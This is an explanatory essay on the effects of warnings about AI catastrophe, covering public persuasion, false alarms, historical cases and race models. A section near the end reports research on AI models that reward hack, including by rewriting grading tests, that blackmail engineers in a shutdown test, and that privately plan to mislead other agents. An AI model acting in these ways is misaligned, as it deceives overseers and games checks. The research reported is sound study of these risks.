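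The focus groups also suggest that a national average can hide large differences between audiences. If a message persuades liberals and irritates conservatives, a survey of everyone may show no overall effect.

### From opinions to action

The table separates what each AI study found about beliefs, policy support and action.

| Study | Compared with | Beliefs | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
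| Hoes and Gilardi | People who read no headlines | Catastrophe seems more possible, with no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Not among the main results | Not among the main results |
| Johanna | A control group | The fearful article raised perceived risk most | All articles raised support for regulation, and the fearful one did most for a pause | Slightly stronger intentions to read and talk about the risks |
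| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages about AI | No measure | No measure | People chose extinction least often as a reason to act |
| Engagious | An earlier script | A real incident made catastrophe more plausible | High with or without fear of catastrophe | No measure |
| Hou and colleagues | The same readers beforehand | AI seemed worse for society and safety tests less effective | No measure | No measure |

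The strongest evidence is that reading about catastrophic risk makes people think it more possible, at least for a few minutes. The evidence on policy support is thinner and comes mostly from Johanna's dissertation. The evidence on action consists only of people's intentions or their guesses about what would make them act. Hoes and Gilardi offered some participants a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs.

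*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions toward vaccination. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people took the vaccine.

A simple experiment could test whether warnings lead to real action. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about extinction, job losses or something unrelated, then offer them all a chance to write to their representative and count the letters from each group. They would need a large sample, because few people write such letters. If 1% normally write and a warning raises this to 1.5%, each group would need almost 8,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

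Small effects like this could still matter. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views, and if one view in 10,000 had led to a letter, lawmakers would have received 11,000. Average opinion may also be a poor guide to the few people who join a campaign or change careers. In Johanna's experiment, the fearful article more than quadrupled the share of people who rated the risk extremely high, and those people may be the most likely to act. But nobody checked whether they acted or still rated the risk that high a month later.

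The AI experiments also measured reactions to warnings read in a single sitting. Outside the laboratory, people hear such warnings for years while no catastrophe happens, and may come to believe them less.

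## Whether warnings that do not come true breed complacency

A disaster that someone warned of can fail to happen because people prevented it, because it was never coming, or because the risk was real and people were lucky. If a bridge is still standing a year after an engineer warned that it was about to fall, the city may have repaired it, the engineer may have misread the plans, or the bridge may be dangerously weak but no lorry heavy enough to bring it down has crossed it. Commuters can't tell which is true just by seeing that the bridge is still standing. Jonas's plea not to mock alarmists does not excuse an engineer who misread the plans.

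If the city did repair the bridge, it also removed the most obvious sign that the bridge needed repair. Successful prevention makes the original danger look exaggerated, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Voters who conclude that the city wasted its money may refuse to pay for the next repair. Protection can also make a danger look smaller before the danger has passed. *The insurance effect* (Tykocinski, 2023) describes how owning a gas mask can make people think a missile attack is less likely, although a mask cannot stop a missile.

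### Why most sound warnings are followed by nothing

If a forecaster correctly gives a disaster a 10% chance, nothing happens nine times out of ten. A forecaster who gives ten such warnings about unrelated dangers has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing one come true. Suppose listeners start out thinking the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% for every warning. After ten warnings and no disasters, they should still give the 10% figure a 28% chance of being right.

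Under the cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters have used for decades, a warning is worth acting on if the probability of the disaster is greater than the cost of prevention divided by the loss that prevention would avert. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical disaster that would cost $100 billion and that a government could rule out for $5 billion.

| | Disaster would have come (10%) | Disaster would not have come (90%) | Average cost |
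|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent it | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Do nothing | $100 billion | $0 | $10 billion |

A government that can spend $5 billion to prevent a 10% risk of a $100 billion loss should do so, because the expected loss is $10 billion. If prevention cost more than that, the government would do better to accept the risk. A government that faces ten such decisions and always acts will spend $50 billion to avoid an average loss of $100 billion, but about nine of its ten payments will turn out to have been unnecessary.

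Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. The average loss from a missed eruption is then $4 million, so correctly forecasting one saves as much as eight false alarms cost. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they calculated that their forecasting method could have cut the losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. This assumes that officials would have closed the mountain at every alarm and that hikers would have stayed away.

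The rule is less useful for human extinction. If extinction is counted as an unlimited loss, the rule justifies any expense to prevent it at any probability above zero, even when the danger is invented.

### What false alarms do to later responses

People may stop responding to alarms even if it would be right to respond to every one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in the laboratory and published the results in a 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*. Experimenters told volunteers that they were about to receive a painful shock, then cancelled it. In his basic set-up, three successive warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any time before it. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that every false alarm made the volunteers trust the warnings less.

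About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can study the effect of false alarms outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more in an area where that share was one standard deviation higher.

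Later surveys gave mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people did not know how often their county's alarms were false, but were less likely to take shelter in counties with more false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought that 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the average for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken protective action. After a false alarm, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

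Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, whereas the surveys relied on people's memories and intentions and could not include anyone a tornado had killed. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter did not measure. Most likely, false alarms do some harm, but far less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Experiments on winter weather warnings fit this conclusion. Lim and colleagues note that lowering the false alarm rate in a University of Washington experiment did not significantly improve compliance, although PreventionWeb describes that experiment as evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

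Issuing fewer warnings can mean missing more disasters. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters raised their threshold for warnings, and between 2011 and 2015 the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes they warned of fell from 75% to 58%. Missed disasters also affect trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which people who received forecasts prone to false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer believed predictions of safety.

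Stating the probability of harm in a warning can reduce the complacency that wrong forecasts cause. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. When the chance was that high, students who saw the probability bought protection 88% of the time, compared with 62% for students who saw only advice to buy it. Wrong forecasts made both groups less likely to follow the next alarm, but the effect was larger for those who saw only advice. In a follow-up, explaining how the advice was calculated did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

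Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises agencies to explain why an alarm was false, because people's response to the next warning will then usually not fall. Mackie says a long series of false alarms does more damage than a single one. Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, had eight false alarms in four years. Its mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming, though the head of the town's senior centre thought the alarms had left her staff better prepared.

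AI warnings differ from these alarms in two ways. A tornado warning asks people to spend a few minutes in a basement, while a treaty on superintelligence could deprive them of decades of benefits, so they have more reason to doubt the warning behind it. Tornado warnings also expire, usually within an hour, but a warning that AI may someday kill everyone has no end date. It may never officially become a false alarm, but people can gradually stop believing it without anyone having to explain why nothing has happened yet.

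### Could "we prevented it" excuse any warning?

Anyone whose warning did not come true can say that the warning worked. Critics object that this makes warnings of disaster unfalsifiable, since any outcome can be taken as support for them. Mackie compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. This is a good reason to buy insurance, but it does not show that the premium was fair. An insurer can check the premium by counting fires in thousands of similar houses. For a single threatened disaster, the only way to check is to find out what would have happened if nobody had acted, which researchers call the counterfactual. Three well-known cases show that this is sometimes possible.

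### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory. When 1999 became 2000, many computers would have read "00" as 1900 and calculated that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

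The Y2K bug was real. Engineers could test a computer before 2000 by setting its clock forward, and many computers failed. Some faults remained. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Y2K repairs may have cost more than necessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. Only 28% of American schools had their most important systems ready four months before the deadline, and they also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued that for many less important systems, it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

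The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because the countries that spent little benefited from those that spent a lot. Software companies sold corrected programs everywhere, and latecomers could use repair methods that others had tested. Some of the countries that spent little also relied less on computers. It would be fair to credit the programmers with preventing failures in critical systems such as banking, and to blame their managers for treating every office computer as critical.

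### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and, after later amendments, phased them out.

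In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and the summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

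These simulations strongly counter the objection that a claim to have prevented a disaster can never be tested. Chemists can use laboratory experiments to study the reactions that destroy ozone. The models can be wrong, so scientists check them by entering actual emissions and comparing the results with measured ozone. The ozone layer has begun to recover. If the hole had kept growing at its old pace while CFC levels fell, that would have been evidence against the warning.

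The weakest part of the 2009 simulation is its assumption that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year for eight decades. Nobody can show that it would have, and governments would probably have acted once people began to get sunburned within minutes. The simulation is therefore a conditional forecast of what unlimited CFC use would have done, and it does not show how much of that damage the treaty alone prevented.

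### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

Early in 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The campaign began on 1 October. By the time officials stopped it in December, about 45 million people had received the vaccine, but the virus had never spread beyond the base.

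The outbreak had ended months before the first injection, so nobody could plausibly say that the vaccine had prevented a pandemic. The vaccine also caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. David Sencer, who had recommended the campaign as head of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job.

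The outcome does not prove that preparing was a mistake. To use invented numbers, if a pandemic had a 5% chance of occurring and would have killed 200,000 Americans, half of whom the vaccine could have saved, the campaign would have saved 5,000 lives on average, far more than the side effect killed. But officials could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared, as Russell Alexander, a member of their advisory committee, had suggested. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that flu would spread faster than clinics could respond.

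Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to use it. Officials had also not decided beforehand what evidence would make them reconsider. The campaign went ahead even after months with no new cases. If they had decided this in advance, they could have responded to the same warning at much less cost.

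### AI warnings whose dates have passed

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited GPT-2 as a model that was called "too dangerous to release" and turned out to be harmless.

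Withholding GPT-2 probably prevented little. Two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy in August 2019, and no wave of abuse followed. OpenAI was right that people would misuse machine-written text, but they did so on a large scale only with later, better models. OpenAI also claimed less than people remember. It said it was not sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months. The nine-month delay itself did little harm, so under the cost-loss rule even a small risk could have justified it, but the episode later made other warnings easier to dismiss.

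Dario Amodei gave a more specific warning to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. That period ended in July 2026 without any publicly known attack of this kind. In May 2025, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices serious help with such weapons. The absence of an attack could mean that the safeguards worked, that AI still wasn't much help, or that nobody capable had tried.

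Researchers can test a model with its safeguards switched off, much as engineers tested computers before 2000 by setting their clocks forward, and measure whether it helps novices with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. If it doesn't help, the safeguards can't be credited with preventing an attack. If it does, the danger was real, but crediting the safeguards would still require evidence that attackers tried to use the model and that the safeguards stopped them.

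Other predicted dates are approaching. The *AI 2027* forecasters have already moved their date. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if he won, and Yudkowsky owes him about $200 if humanity survives. The bet is unusually clear about the date and what counts as losing.

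When a predicted catastrophe does not happen, that is stronger evidence against a confident forecast than against a moderate one. Suppose a listener is undecided between a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, as Evan Hubinger does, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the listener's confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 47%, because Hubinger also expected survival. If the forecaster had said 95%, it should fall to about 5%. Neither people who give moderate probabilities nor their critics can therefore rely on the final outcome to show who was right.

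### Saying in advance what would count as being wrong

Someone who gives a moderate probability of catastrophe can still be held to predictions about what will happen in the meantime. For example, a researcher might write, "If governments do not require outside testing, I think there is a 10% chance that someone will use AI to kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon by the end of 2030. If models without safeguards still give novices no measurable help by the end of 2028, I will cut that to 2%." The second sentence gives critics something to check two years before the deadline, and the result could count against the researcher's estimate even if no disaster ever settles the question.

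Someone who warns of a catastrophe should also say beforehand what evidence would show that prevention had worked, such as a record of serious attempts that safeguards blocked. Otherwise it is too easy to find evidence of success afterwards. None of this would turn a rough guess into a reliable probability, but it would let others see whether whoever made the guess revises it when the evidence changes.

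Governments can protect themselves against false alarms by making their responses easy to reverse. An essay in New Humanist from winter 2025 points out that laws outlast the panics that produce them, and argues that rules made out of fear of superintelligence should have limited scope and expiry dates. It notes that the EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but does not expire automatically. Expiry dates are also risky, because legislators may let a rule lapse after ten years without a disaster when the rule itself prevented one. If the Montreal Protocol had needed renewal, for example, reviewers who only counted skin cancers would have found little reason to keep it. They would have had to simulate the world without the treaty to see how strong the case for renewal was.

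## Whether warnings can bring the danger closer

A false alarm wastes money and erodes trust. A warning can also help cause the harm it describes, as the rumour about Merton's bank did, and in that case a stronger warning makes matters worse. With AI, this could happen in four ways. Governments and companies may race for a technology they have heard is decisive. Developers may add safety measures that only postpone a failure until their systems are more powerful. AI models may learn bad behaviour from text about AI behaving badly. And frightened people may give up or turn violent.

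### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. The two men warned that uranium might make possible "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked for closer contact between the government and physicists, faster experiments and a supply of uranium, but did not ask Roosevelt to prevent such bombs.

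Six years later the United States had atomic bombs and Germany was not close to building one. German army officials had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, so for most of the project the Americans were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

The letter had less effect than its fame suggests. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which at first spent $6,000 on experiments. The large American effort began only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Szilard's fear was also reasonable, because German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists had already written to their war ministry about explosives.

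Keeping quiet had risks too. Szilard helped persuade American physicists to stop publishing their work on fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the articles had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge him to build one too.

Unlike Szilard, most people who warn about AI today ask for restraint, but their listeners may accept only half of the message. A general who hears that superintelligence would be all-powerful and would kill whoever built it may believe only that it would be all-powerful, and so have a reason to build it before anyone else does.

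### Companies that began with a warning

Several leading AI companies exist partly because their founders feared AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in an interview the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, in an email later released in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others announced OpenAI in December. Five years later, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which describes its strategy as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers focused on safety to be among the leaders.

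Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know.

Large companies had commercial reasons to develop AI even without these founders. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google and others then hurried to catch up. The warnings probably sped up the development of powerful AI, though nobody can say by how much. They also brought leaders who take the danger seriously into the field, and whether that makes up for the lost time depends on how those leaders act when safety becomes expensive.

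### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals would not hold back, however bad they thought the disaster would be. In the model, which dates from December 2025, two players can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it isn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 8 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The player who deploys first expects a net gain of 0.8 × 30 − 8 = 16, before counting the 20% chance of disaster. The player who waits gets no prize but faces the same chance of disaster, because the rival deploys.

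| Cost of the disaster to each player | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −20 | 16 |
| 1,000 | −184 | −200 | 16 |

Making the disaster ten times worse lowers both scores by the same amount, so the advantage of going first stays at 16. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, yet each deploys at an expected loss. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a player will go first once the prize is worth more than 10, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 35. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, that second threshold rises to 260, which enlarges the region.

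The result depends mainly on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and just as unsafely. Suppose that when one player holds back, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. Holding back then scores −20q in the first row and −200q in the second. A player should go first if q is above 20% when the disaster costs 100, but only if q is above 92% when it costs 1,000. A warning that makes the disaster look worse therefore encourages restraint unless the players are almost sure that their rival would deploy anyway.

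Tan's model assumes that the players are already in a race, which explains why an earlier model reached the opposite conclusion. As Tan describes it, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, but their players are still choosing whether to start racing. Which model applies in practice depends on whether companies and governments are already racing, and the answer may change if they can check on each other.

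The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser in the example were guaranteed about 42% of the prize, neither player would deploy until the prize was worth 60, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them together. The players don't need to fear the disaster equally, although Tan lists equal fear among the model's assumptions. Each player compares its own loss if it deploys with its own loss if its rival does, so the loss cancels whatever its size.

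Tan expects a warning shot to change little in the AI race, though many people hope it would end the race. It would raise the players' estimates of the harm from a disaster, but that harm cancels out when a player thinks its own system and its rival's are equally safe. If a player thinks its own system is safer, a warning shot could even speed up the race. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The advantage of going first then rises from 16 to 26 if the harm from a disaster is 100, and to 116 if the harm is 1,000. Founders who thought that AI was deadly and that they would handle it better than Google reasoned this way.

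But an accident can also teach developers that their own systems are harder to control than they thought. If the player in the example cut its estimate of safety from 80% to 20%, and expected its rival's system to be no safer, the expected prize would fall to 6. This is less than the cost of deployment, so the player would have no reason to go first. A warning shot that made developers less confident in their own systems could therefore slow the race even in Tan's model.

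Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the player who deploys. The developer would deposit money beforehand and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster to make the developer as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much against global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help. In the example, a deposit of 40 would raise the prize needed for a player to go first from 10 to 20.

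The model is an argument about incentives, not a test of them. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction, but it could have accelerated for many other reasons. The incidents of summer 2026 are a better test because they were closer to warning shots.

### Safety measures that postpone a fall

A warning may persuade developers to make their systems somewhat safer without persuading them to stop. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that this could be worse than doing nothing. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if someone gives it to her, she will die instead of breaking her ankle.

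Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

One objection is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, preventing any such failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it is much harder to achieve near-perfect control than to cause damage. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a late lapse would be worse than an early one. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but the argument works only if failure is certain or nearly certain.

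People could also limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, but doubt that any would contain a very powerful system. They also concede that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber up and give her something to grab as she fell, so she might fall from a greater height and still be hurt less.

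The strongest objection is about what happens after the first failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is dangerous for five years and a failure does 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. The table compares levels of safety when the first failure ends AI development and when development continues despite it.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected harm if the first failure ends development | Expected harm if development continues |
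|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the yearly risk from 50% to 20% increases the expected harm, as the argument predicts. Cutting it further to 10% reduces the harm again, so the danger comes from reducing the risk only partway. If development continues after each failure, every improvement in safety helps. Withholding safety measures makes sense only if a small early disaster would make people stop development, and Tan's model predicts that it would not.

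Cappelen and colleagues consider a related objection, that a bad first failure might end AI development forever while a mild one would not. They call this naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. Their own reasoning counts only against measures that let developers continue, not against a treaty that halts development, and it gives people who issue warnings a reason to ask for limits on capability as well as better safeguards.

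### What AI models learn from text about bad AI

Language models learn by predicting text, and much of what people have written about AI describes it lying, seizing power or resisting shutdown. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves that way, and then behave that way itself.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that described the AI model Claude as often "reward hacking", meaning getting high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of a task. The documents contained no examples of this behaviour. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. Training on documents that described Claude as never reward hacking lowered the rate to 3.5%.

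More realistic training afterwards removed almost all of the worst effects, such as rewriting the test that grades the model's code, though small increases in milder behaviour remained. In another experiment, the researchers gave models ordinary helpfulness training and then rewarded them for reward hacking. The models trained on the bad documents produced much more reasoning about maximising reward than the others, which suggests that later training can hide an effect without removing it. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and acknowledge that they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on.

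In the largest test so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They then generated thousands of scenarios from writing on AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned option in each. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option, before and after the further training that turns a model into a helpful assistant.

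| Text about AI | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| About 1% misaligned-AI text added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned-AI text added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| About 1% aligned-AI text added throughout | 9% | 13% |

Adding text about misaligned AI made the models worse at first. But when the text was included throughout initial training, they ended up better after later training than models trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. The harm lasted only when the text was added at the end of initial training. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, including the text throughout made no difference even before the later training.

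These models were much smaller than commercial ones, and multiple-choice answers are a crude measure of how a model would act. The filter also removed discussion of AI in general, including science fiction about evil machines, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing warnings of catastrophe.

A commercial model provides some evidence too. In May 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which engineers planned to shut it down. A year later, according to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blamed the behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Futurism accused the company of shifting the blame to everyone who had ever written about AI.

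*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the announcement, puts more of the blame on Anthropic. It concludes that safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools the model had in the test. In the unfamiliar test, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI behaves, probably from science fiction. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through further reinforcement learning. These results show that good examples help, but they don't show that warnings had caused the blackmail.

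Training a model on text about bad people may do more damage than training it on text about bad AI. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) put groups of five AI agents in charge of a simulated lake for a year. If the agents took too many fish, the stock collapsed. Groups of ordinary agents always lasted the year. When the researchers replaced one agent with a model trained on the misaligned-AI text from Tice and colleagues, only 5 of 15 groups lasted. When the replacement was a model trained on documents saying that people mostly use AI to exploit others, no group lasted, and in every run that agent privately planned to mislead the others. Neither model had gone through the full safety training of a commercial system.

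The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes from the reward-hacking study that publishing descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make AI more likely to cause it. But the public and other researchers need those descriptions. Developers can instead leave the most harmful documents out of their models' training data or add better ones. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good behavior worked far better than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it, so a model can be trained on text about the danger and still learn to behave well.

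### Despair and violence

People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to invest in the future, including in efforts to prevent that. Tan cites an economic model by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they spend less on reducing the risk. A safety project might take twenty years to produce benefits. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, there is an 82% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit, but at 5% the chance is only 36%. The effect is weaker for projects that produce benefits sooner, such as a law that takes effect next year.

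In the best-known survey of despair about the future, Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change in 2021, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey could not show whether warnings or the warming itself had caused their despair, or whether those who agreed did less to limit climate change. Fear of AI can lead to action as well as resignation. Forbes reported in 2025 that a student who doubted she would live to graduate had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and gone to work for the Center for AI Safety.

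A few people have threatened or used violence. Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving information about a threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors alleged the man had carried a document that warned of human extinction and advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

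Journalists have also connected fear of AI with the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about superintelligence. Police have linked the group's members to several killings between 2022 and 2025. The victims included a landlord in a dispute with his tenants and a border agent who had stopped a car. None worked on AI, so the killings are weak evidence that warnings about AI lead to violence.

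The movement as a whole has been peaceful. Its members usually write open letters, lobby and march, and occasionally go on hunger strike or block doorways. PauseAI forbids violence. Critics often cite a 2023 article in Time in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and he has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals.

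Someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone, and that no lawful means can stop them, may conclude that violence is justified. People who issue warnings can make that conclusion less likely by being honest about their uncertainty and pointing to lawful action that could work. They can also point out that an attack on one company would leave its rivals racing and would probably reduce public support for the cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points towards the Republicans, whereas nonviolent protests earlier in the decade had increased support for the protesters' side.

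## What the AI warnings of 2023 to 2026 changed

People who warn about AI hope to convince the public, so that voters demand action and developers have to accept limits. By December 2026 their warnings had reached a very large audience, and politicians of both parties had responded. But Congress had not passed a law to slow AI development, and the companies' new promises to the federal government were voluntary.

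### Similar warnings with very different reach

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said what more senior people had been saying since 2023. The table compares his resignation with four earlier warnings.

| Warning | What it said | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Left Google to speak freely about AI's risks | An interview in the New York Times, so no comparable count |
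| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Left OpenAI, where he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma, 9 February 2026 | Left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril" | More than 10 million views |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,171 signatures, later about 1,400 |
| Jacob Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Left Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" | 169 million views by 13 September |

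The day after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Scoop* reported that his post had 115 million views. Four days later, the blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that it had 169 million, 28 times Leike's total. Each appearance on a screen counts as a view, so one person can account for several and may not have read the post.

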